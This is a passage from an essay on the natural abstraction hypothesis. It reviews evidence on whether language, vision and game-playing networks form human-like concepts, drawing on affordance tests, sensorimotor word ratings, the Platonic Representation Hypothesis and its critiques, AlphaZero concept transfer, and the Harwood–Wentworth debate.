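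Wentworth also reports that the method mainly fails when the two random regions are very close together or overlap. If two regions share 20 variables, the table must contain at least 20 patterns, because each shared variable has some noise of its own and cannot be calculated from the others. A hand on a lock is much more like two close or overlapping regions than two distant ones.

The experiment supports premise 2, that most information about a thing disappears on the way to distant places. It can't support premise 3, because nothing in the network learns, predicts or wants anything. One commenter noted that a statistical summary of a single region would probably also pick up internal activity that nobody outside can see. An agent inside the region might need information about that activity. The commenter also pointed out that real systems often adjust many parts to keep some quantity steady,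 whereas Wentworth chose his weights at random.

Wentworth had hoped to treat more complicated systems as roughly linear within small areas, but he gave this up when he realised that chaos can't be recognised by looking at a small area. To find out whether minds use such summaries, researchers would have to train a learner in a world whose summaries are known and then look for those summaries inside the learner. Most studies of neural networks instead compare a trained network with people.

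### Three reasons for a gap

Suppose someone tests a neural network for knowledge of which side the notch is on, and the network does no better than chance.

A network may fail a test about the lock's notch for three reasons. First, it may have received only reports from twenty steps away, which contain 0.0001 bits about the notch. It then needs new data, because neither more training on those reports nor a better test will help. Second, it may have received clear pictures of the lock but been rewarded only for naming the colour, so it never learned to register the notch. It then needs new training on the same pictures. Third, it may register the notch well, but the question may be in a form that it handles badly. In that case, the remedy is a better test. Only the first failure could result from distance.

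Language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, are a harder case. They resemble extremely distant observers in having no contact with the things people write about, but text reaches them through people, who are amplifiers. Text can transmit a close-range concept without the close-range facts needed to apply it. For example, someone sharpening a knife can feel a burr and write about it. A reader on another continent then learns that burrs exist and what to do about them, but not whether a particular knife has one.

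Writers also leave out much of the information that reaches distant observers, such as the colour of a ripe banana, because everyone can see it. So text filters information by what people think is worth mentioning, which is very different from how noise in the air filters it.

### Drying your feet with a shirt

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) tested whether statistics about words are enough to show what objects can be used for. One of their main targets was latent semantic analysis, a program that counts how often each of some 60,000 words appears in each of 30,473 encyclopedia articles. It then uses singular value decomposition, the technique in Wentworth's experiment, to reduce the counts for each word to 300 or 400 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. On an English test, the program picked out synonyms about as well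 as non-native speakers did, and its developers suggested that people might infer most of what words refer to from experience with words alone.

Glenberg and Robertson wrote short stories in which someone uses an object in an unusual way. A newspaper can protect your face from the wind, for example, but a matchbook can't. In another story, Erik has waded barefoot in a lake and uses his shirt, his glasses or his towel to get dry. In three experiments, people easily told the sensible uses from the absurd ones, but the program could not. Because the researchers had chosen the objects so that, by the program's measure, the shirt and the glasses were equally unrelated to the rest of the story, the result shows that the program misses something, but not how often this matters in ordinary text.

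They explained people's success by affordances, the things that can be done with an object. On their account, a reader links each phrase to an object, or to a memory of how such an object looks and feels. The reader then works out the object's affordances and checks whether the actions fit together. "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb" makes sense if Jareb is a person but not if he is a pet fish.

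Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, repeated the test with three neural language models. These models give a probability p for each word in its context, so the researchers could measure how surprising a word was:

surprisal = −log₂ p

A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A model that has learned what shirts and glasses can do should give "glasses" the higher surprisal in Erik's story. Across 18 stories, GPT-3 gave higher surprisal to the objects that wouldn't work than to those that would, but two smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, showed no reliable difference. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many adjustable numbers as either of them and learned from far more text.

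Jones and colleagues also asked students to rate how sensible each story was, and analysed the answers of 123 of them. Whether the object could do the job accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal accounted for 13 per cent, so GPT-3 captured only part of what people know.

All three models learned from text and none had a body, so bodily experience can't explain the difference between GPT-3 and the smaller models. Text evidently contains some information about affordances that the smaller models failed to extract, so it is risky to treat GPT-3's remaining shortfall as proof of what text lacks. According to *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a report on a workshop where Glenberg and Jones presented this research, Glenberg thinks people understand many affordances by simulating the situation with their senses and muscles. Jones and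 colleagues say their results fit this idea, but would fit equally well if the models lacked innate concepts or the ability to reason step by step.

An earlier study by Brendan Johns and Michael Jones suggests that the problem is missing information. They added people's ratings of how things look and feel to statistics about words. The combined method ranked towels above shirts and shirts above glasses, as people do. This shows that perceptual information can close the gap, although more text might have closed it too.

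The failure may also come partly from the probe, because surprisal depends on what people write as well as on what is physically possible. Someone who dries their feet with a shirt may never mention it, so a model could have learned that shirts absorb water and still give the sentence a low probability.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

In a larger comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) questioned models directly. They used existing human ratings of about 4,442 English words on 18 scales. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to imagine, don't refer to any particular sense or movement. Six measure how strongly people experience what the word stands for through sight, touch, hearing, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five measure how strongly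 they experience it through actions of the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the mouth and throat, the torso or the rest of the head.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini answered almost the same questions. The researchers had to ask how "human beings" experience each word instead of how "you" do, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the median correlation between people's ratings and those of the two GPT models.

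| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensory scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Eleven sensory and motor scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The published study also checked whether a model agrees with individual people as well as people agree with one another. The next table gives the number of scales on which the researchers found no sign that the model did worse than people.

| Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
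|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can beat this standard, agreeing with people better than they agree with each other, without matching their consensus closely. Suppose each person's ratings are a shared consensus plus independent noise, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.36. The consensus then correlates with each person's ratings at √0.36, or 0.6. A model that correlates with the consensus at only 0.7 will correlate with each person's ratings at 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, which is higher than 0.36. GPT-4 beat the standard on touch, but its ratings may still have been some way from the consensus.

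Xu and colleagues also compared the relationships between words. "Pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses", for instance, even though all three have a smell. For the GPT models, the match with people was about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, and about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For the Google models, it was between 0.2 and 0.25 lower on both. All four models matched people less well on the sensory and motor scales, but only the GPT models clearly show the steady decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor.

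GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. If seeing images helps, agreement with people's ratings should improve most on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. On the sight scale, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. Ratings for touch also improved, which is plausible because people can often see that a thing is soft or rough.

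The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because the companies changed other things between models and published few details. But we would expect these results if the text-only models lacked some information that images contain.

GPT-3.5's scores also show how little text resembles the information that reaches a distant observer. Its ratings matched people's less well for sight (0.27) than for movements of the feet and legs (0.38). If a language model were simply a distant observer, sight should have been one of its best scales, since light carries most of the information about everyday objects across a room.

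Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor results on the motor scales. People may write about movements less often than about sights and sounds, or motor concepts may depend more on having a body. Better writing about movement would help only if the first explanation is right. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations. Its four main models date from around 2023, but the researchers found that a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, performed much like GPT-4.

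Other researchers have reached a more optimistic conclusion about objects. A Chinese group found that human-like object concepts developed spontaneously in models trained on language and images, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' news report *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025).

### A gap that training can close

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested whether extra training could improve a model's sensory and motor ratings of words without any new experience of the world. They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. They then tested it on 1,572 other words and compared how the words related to one another in its ratings and in people's.

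| Further training | Match with people on English words |
|---|---|
| None | 0.192 |
| English ratings, all eleven scales | 0.724 |
| Dutch ratings, sensory scales only | 0.577 |

The Dutch ratings contained nothing about movement, yet they raised the match on the motor scales from 0.105 to 0.345.

Ratings of one set of words include no specific facts about other words, so for the new words the model must have combined what it had already learned about them with a general pattern from the ratings. For "shouter", for example, it now gave high scores to hearing and to the mouth. A large part of the original gap was therefore due to training, and the information in text was better than the model's first answers suggested.

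The improvement went beyond better use of the rating scale. Otherwise, the words that the model rated most accurately before training should still have been among its most accurate afterward, but its accuracy on a word before training had almost no relation to its accuracy on that word after training.

The form of the training mattered a great deal. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on people's judgements written as questions and answers, it improved only slightly at giving ratings. Its correlation with people on the touch scale rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 after training on English ratings, and on five of the eleven scales it did not improve. A person who had learned that velvet is something we know by touch could normally express this either as a rating or as an answer to a question. The trained model seems to have learned something narrower than a concept, at least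 if a concept should be available for other uses.

Asking models to describe concepts can also reveal a gap that ratings hide. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models generated properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in two earlier experiments, and the models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. But the study also examined Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and found features related to the senses, internal states and social life. So a model can contain the relevant kind of information and still not use it as people do when it describes a concept.

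Failing to find a feature in such a search is weaker evidence than finding one. Researchers often use a linear probe, which checks whether a weighted sum of the activity inside a network gives the right answer. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* argues that when a network with limited capacity learns to predict the next word, it mainly preserves information that is both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, the product of frequency and usefulness determines what the network preserves.

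An agent that can store either the colour of a box or the position of its notch, but not both, faces the same trade-off. Different information is useful to it, though, because a language model is rewarded for predicting words, while an agent's rewards depend on what happens to it. A detail about grip might barely help a model predict text but matter a great deal to somebody holding a glass. If a probe then failed to find that detail in a language model, this would show that training gave little reward for keeping it, and the detail could still have reached the model.

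### Watching and trying

A network can learn about affordances, or what can be done with objects, from watching. *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (2022) trained a network to predict how simulated objects would move during an interaction. The network never chose an action, yet its internal activity came to distinguish the objects' affordances, including ones it had not observed. On a first inspection, the differences made sense; for instance, rolling was associated with rotation.

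Networks trained on three-dimensional simulations did better than ordinary vision models trained on a similar task with flat images. The weakness of image-trained networks may therefore come at least partly from the kind of data they receive. But rolling is easy to see, so the study is less informative about properties such as friction, which may not be visible until something slips.

Watching has a more serious limitation when the person being watched is good at the job. Suppose a network learns from videos of an expert opening the locked boxes, and the notch is too small for the camera to pick up. The expert always chooses the right key, so half the videos show the brass key, half show the steel key, and every box opens. In the videos,

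P(box opens | brass key) = 1

If the network controls a robot and picks up the brass key itself, however,

P(box opens | do(brass key)) = ½

The expert is skilled enough to open every box in the videos, so the network can predict perfectly that each one will open, but the videos contain no evidence that locks have notches. After a few jammed locks, an acting network would at least learn that something it can't see affects whether a box opens, and it could then move its camera closer.

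The advantage depends on whether the data include failures and whether anyone looks closely enough to find their cause, not necessarily on acting itself. A network that watched a beginner try keys at random would see half the locks jam and could learn the same lesson. An agent that acts for itself is more likely to encounter failures and find their causes, because it makes its own mistakes and can choose where to look next.

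Researchers could compare three networks of the same size to separate the effects of information from those of training. The first would learn to control a gripper with a camera on it to open boxes. The second would receive recordings of everything the first one sensed and did, but would only learn to predict what came next. The third would learn to predict recordings from a camera across the room. Researchers could then test how easily each network learns to report which side the notch is on in boxes it hasn't seen before.

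| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The first two networks do well and the third fails | The distant camera missed the information |
| Only the first does well | Training to act made the network preserve the notch |
| All three fail, but the first still opens the boxes | The test is a poor probe, or the notch is only a control signal |
| All three do well | The information reached the distant camera after all |

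The second result would be the most damaging to premise 3, because the first two networks would have received the same information from the same place. The first result would show that close-range data matter, but not whether an agent has to act on them. The robot policies handled objects better when they also learned to predict touch, which suggests that training to act and training to predict may work best together.

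Researchers could also repeat the experiment with two grippers, one that opens five centimetres and another that opens ten. If both networks learned a general rule relating object width to gripper width, each should predict what the other can pick up, given the other gripper's size. If each learned only a list of objects its own gripper can grasp, their predictions would differ for every object between five and ten centimetres wide.

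## What follows for claims that representations converge

"Converged" can mean at least four things, and two networks that disagree about which objects they can pick up could still count as having converged, depending on which is meant. The *common-pool* claim is that minds draw their concepts from one limited stock, although each may draw different ones. The *same-use* claim is that they end up using the same concepts. The *learnability* claim is that each could learn the other's concepts if it needed them. The *similar-code* claim is that they store what they know in similar ways.

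The agent with the two keys and the agent that sorts boxes by colour show that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Notch and colour can belong to the same pool, yet neither agent uses the other's concept, though each could learn it in a minute. Sotala's navigators and chart-readers had the same information about a boat's progress, but they encoded it so differently that learning each other's concepts was hard. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Jenner and Chan point out that agents with a common pool might still select almost entirely different abstractions from it, and a future AI might then use natural abstractions that people don't understand.

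| Claim | What would count against it | Effect of close-range agency |
|---|---|---|
| Common pool | Capable minds keep forming useful concepts from outside any shared stock | Survives if the pool includes close-range concepts, which makes it much larger |
| Same use | Capable minds in the same surroundings use different concepts | Directly threatened |
| Learnability | A concept stays out of reach despite good teaching, instruments and close access | Survives, but the learner may have to come closer or borrow a sensor |
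| Similar code | Minds with the same information arrange it differently | Threatened where bodies or rewards differ |

Much of the recent evidence about neural networks concerns only the similar-code claim.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different training are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, the shadows are the pictures and text that the networks are trained on.

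A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, and two items count as similar if their lists are similar. To compare a vision network with a language network, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures most similar to it according to the vision network, then did the same for its caption with the language network. The score is the fraction of the ten items that appear in both sets, averaged over all the pictures, so it lies between 0 and 1. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

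Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models better. But the highest score between a vision model and a language model was only about 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

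They also prove that certain networks must converge in an idealised world. These networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. The best similarity to assign to observations a and b is then, apart from a constant,

log₂ [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

where P(a | b) is the probability of finding a near b. If every event gives rise to exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. Both networks therefore learn the same similarities.

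The locked box does not meet that condition. Suppose someone tries the brass key in every box, and half the locks open. For a network whose input includes the notch, "left notch" and "lock opens" have a similarity of log₂(1 / ½), or 1 bit. For a network whose input includes only the colour, "red" and "lock opens" have a similarity of log₂(½ / ½), or 0. Making the networks larger won't remove this difference. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when each kind of observation preserves all the information about the event.

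"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for differences. If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly. As with Ann and Ben, the argument from many tasks works only if the networks draw their tasks from the same pool. The argument from size works only if the same representation is best for all the networks, and the best one for opening locks isn't the best one for sorting by colour.

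Huh and colleagues make some of these exceptions. They say a system that predicts protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane. They see less convergence in robotics, where researchers have no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because slow, expensive hardware limits the data. They also note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. They suggest that when two inputs carry different information, their representations can become only as similar as the shared information allows.

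However, touch and sight detect some of the same properties. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Huh and colleagues expect that this would take some visual experience, and they cite evidence that blind children who gain sight learn it quickly. This is an encouraging sign that concepts can be learned through a new sense, at least for properties that both senses detect.

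### Corrected scores and larger samples

Some similarity scores rise just because networks are large. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. On measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, even unrelated networks score higher when they represent each item with more numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers allow 768 comparisons, and the best of 768 scores will be high partly by chance.

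Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Let s be the real score and τ a level that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. If the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 therefore shrinks to 0.125.

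Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. Better language models matched vision models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. They conclude that networks converge on "who is near whom", which they regard as refining the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

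The nearest-neighbour score can overstate how much two networks agree when the collection is small. A collection of 1,024 pictures may include only a few cars, so both networks give a car the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 pictures but drew the neighbours from as many as 15 million items.

| Items to choose from | Score with ten neighbours | Score with one neighbour |
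|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With the larger collection, the networks shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection can't be the whole explanation. (At least one of those pairs was two sizes of the same language model, which makes agreement easier.)

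Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language networks stayed steady as the collection grew only when they compared each item's nearest 1%, which is 150,000 items in a collection of 15 million. Both networks group cars together. Among a great many cars, however, a language network may match a caption to another about the same model, while a vision network may match a car to one in the same pose, which someone reaching for the door handle needs to know.

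This also limits what we can conclude from the "local" agreement that remained after the correction by Gröger and colleagues. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the representations may mostly agree about broad categories.

The captions may have left out too much. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions improved the match, and Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. The gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that mostly reflects broad categories, the match reached 83 to 92 per cent of the level between two vision networks. On a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent. But when they ranked distances within a single category, such as one kind of dog, it reached 77 to 85 per cent. So these results show a less clear split between coarse agreement and fine disagreement than the neighbour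 counts do.

The trend for more capable language models to have representations more similar to those of vision models has weakened too. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones did not follow the older models' trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to predicting ordinary text. They compared the language models with only one family of vision models, so better vision models might still raise the similarity scores.

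### What a similarity score can hide

Even a high score would say little about concepts for action. Suppose a network describes objects by 100 independent yes-or-no features, all equally important and equally likely to be present. A second network is identical except that it lacks the side of the notch. If similarity depends on how many features two objects share, the correlation between the two networks' distances is

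√(99/100) ≈ 0.995

The second network would look almost perfect, yet it could only guess which key to use.

A low score can also mislead. Suppose two networks both record the colour and the notch, but one gives the notch ten times as much weight as the colour and the other does the reverse. The correlation between their distances is 20/101, or about 0.2, although both contain the same facts. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Smith et al. and Kumar et al. in which networks could behave alike even when their internal representations didn't match. Researchers have to test a network on notches to find out whether it has a concept of the notch.

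The training data are another problem. Most photographs are taken by someone standing far enough back to fit the object in the frame, and most captions mention what a person thought worth saying about it. Vision and language networks therefore both learn from human observers, which could explain why they agree about cars even if not all minds would. This would also fit the finding that language models matched people's ratings less well for movement than for most other things.

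Adding satellite pictures, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the training data, but people would still have chosen the instruments and the scale. Cars and proteins are still real, and the world limits which instruments work. But agreement among networks trained on human records can't show how a learner would divide the world if it gathered its own data at another scale or with its hands.

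### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess system from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games, so any concepts it shares with people can't have come from human records. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the trained network's activity. This is good evidence for a common pool of concepts, at least among players of the same game.

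Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the reverse, concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the method. The team searched for simple patterns of activity that go with a plan (a deliberate series of moves). They kept a pattern only if it contained something present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI system that lacked the concept could learn it from examples.

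They then turned the patterns into puzzles for four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The players solved a first set of puzzles unaided, saw the moves that AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new puzzles than in the first set. One plan was to advance a pawn in front of White's king to gain space, which goes against what most players learn.

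The teaching didn't always work. One concept involved playing for space instead of winning back material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first puzzle but missed it in the later one, so the researchers concluded that the player had probably not learned the concept.

The study provides limited evidence that people can learn concepts from AlphaZero. It tested only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The researchers had also discarded concepts that another machine couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts.

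The study is evidence against the same-use claim. AlphaZero and the grandmasters get the same information from the board and the rules, but AlphaZero gives less weight to material and king safety, and more to space and active pieces. Schut and colleagues suspect that this comes from different objectives and abilities. AlphaZero has no reason to win quickly and plays as if its opponent were perfect. People get tired, so they simplify winning positions, and they may complicate drawn ones in the hope that their opponent makes a mistake. These differences affect which concepts each player uses.

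However, chess can't show whether acting agents need concepts that depend on close-range detail, because the whole position is visible from across the room and the feel of a piece doesn't affect the game. If AlphaZero's concepts had depended on touch, puzzles on paper wouldn't have taught them.

### Harwood's four conditions

In the online essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that minds that share abstractions do so almost entirely because they are alike. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can explain away any failure to converge by pointing to a difference in senses, surroundings, limitations or goals. But if the hypothesis covers only minds with none of these differences, Harwood says, it comes dangerously close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which minds converge if they are exactly the same in every respect.

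His main example is a game on a square grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. An agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. Agent A earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Agent B earns points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner square of 16. With enough memory, either agent could store a separate instruction for every pixel. If their programs have to be short, A needs the categories "top half" and "bottom half", while B needs "rim" and "middle".

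Eight of the 18 pixels in each half belong to the inner square, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is in the inner square. A's and B's categories therefore share 0 bits, as do the colour and the notch. The two agents see the same grid from the same place and have the same memory, so only their goals can explain why their categories differ.

A reader replied that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict the other's actions. That is right, and the same was true for newcomers to the town where people open doors according to notches, but the reply depends on the agents already having different categories.

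Wentworth responded to each of Harwood's conditions. He agreed that minds must live in mostly the same environment but denied that they need similar senses, although minds with very different senses need more ability before they converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they developed useful concepts of both as their abilities grew. He also denied that minds need similar goals or limitations, and said that a failure to converge across such differences is the sort of evidence that would refute the hypothesis. But he did require that minds be in a situation that rewards general-purpose abilities, and that they acquire those abilities.

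On this view, a fully general mind can use nearly all the natural abstractions, though it may learn some only when it needs them. Narrower minds use only some. A mind could do without them, but it would need vastly more computation or data, so reasoning that is both efficient and correct will rely on them.

The infrared example is persuasive, but only as evidence that people can learn such concepts. "Picking them up when it needs them" is also a claim about learning. Wentworth's reply therefore defends the common pool and learnability much better than it defends same use. Agents A and B could each learn the other's categories and still have no reason to use them. Harwood makes a similar point about honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where to find flowers. People can learn what the dances mean, but working it out took years of study by people who particularly wanted to know.

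The appeal to general ability also needs an independent measure of that ability. Otherwise, whenever a mind fails to converge, a defender can say that it wasn't general enough. The theorem on general agents provides one such measure, success at many long goals, but it takes the list of possible states as given.

Harwood offers to design a mind that lacks whichever abstraction someone names. One reader named the counting numbers, along with "bigger", "heavier", "full" and "empty". These are hard cases for him because a mind that acts on several objects would struggle without any notion of how many there are, whereas it is easy to imagine a mind with no use for "top half".

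Wentworth has also narrowed the range of minds that the hypothesis covers. According to *Natural Abstractions*, he hypothesized in 2023 that convergence holds for "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Evolution and neural network training both select locally, since they make small changes and keep the ones that help. The restriction excludes strange minds that somebody might design from scratch, and useful concepts that no series of small improvements would reach.

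The restriction still doesn't exclude the awkward cases. Two networks could learn the pixel game through the same kind of training and need different categories because they earn points for different things. Local selection also produced Thompson's circuit, which depended on the quirks of one chip. The restriction concerns how a mind came about, but what the mind learns also depends on what selection rewarded and what the mind was in contact with at the time.

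### Similar minds in similar positions

The remaining claim about convergence is that minds in the same world should form similar concepts if they have similar sensors and bodies, work at similar ranges and do similar tasks.

Harwood might call this nearly trivial, but it still allows the minds to differ a great deal. They may differ in what they are made of and how they learn, like AlphaZero and human chess players, or in where they grew up, like the American bird experts and the Itza' Maya.

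A claim that representations converge has to be about concepts, not codes. Lang, Jenner and Chan mention an experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a mathematical task. If codes can differ between networks this similar, no set of conditions on bodies and tasks will guarantee that they match.

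Minds can also make up for some differences. An instrument can substitute for a missing sense, an agent can walk closer to an object, and two agents who work together have to learn something about each other's tasks. The conditions matter less for concepts such as number or the energy of a gas than for "climbable" or "street tree".

Researchers could test the claim by adding a second network design to the experiment with two grippers. Robots that have done the same tasks with the same gripper should agree about which objects they can pick up, whichever design they use. All the robots should agree about how many objects are on the table. If the network design mattered more than the gripper, that would be evidence against the claim.
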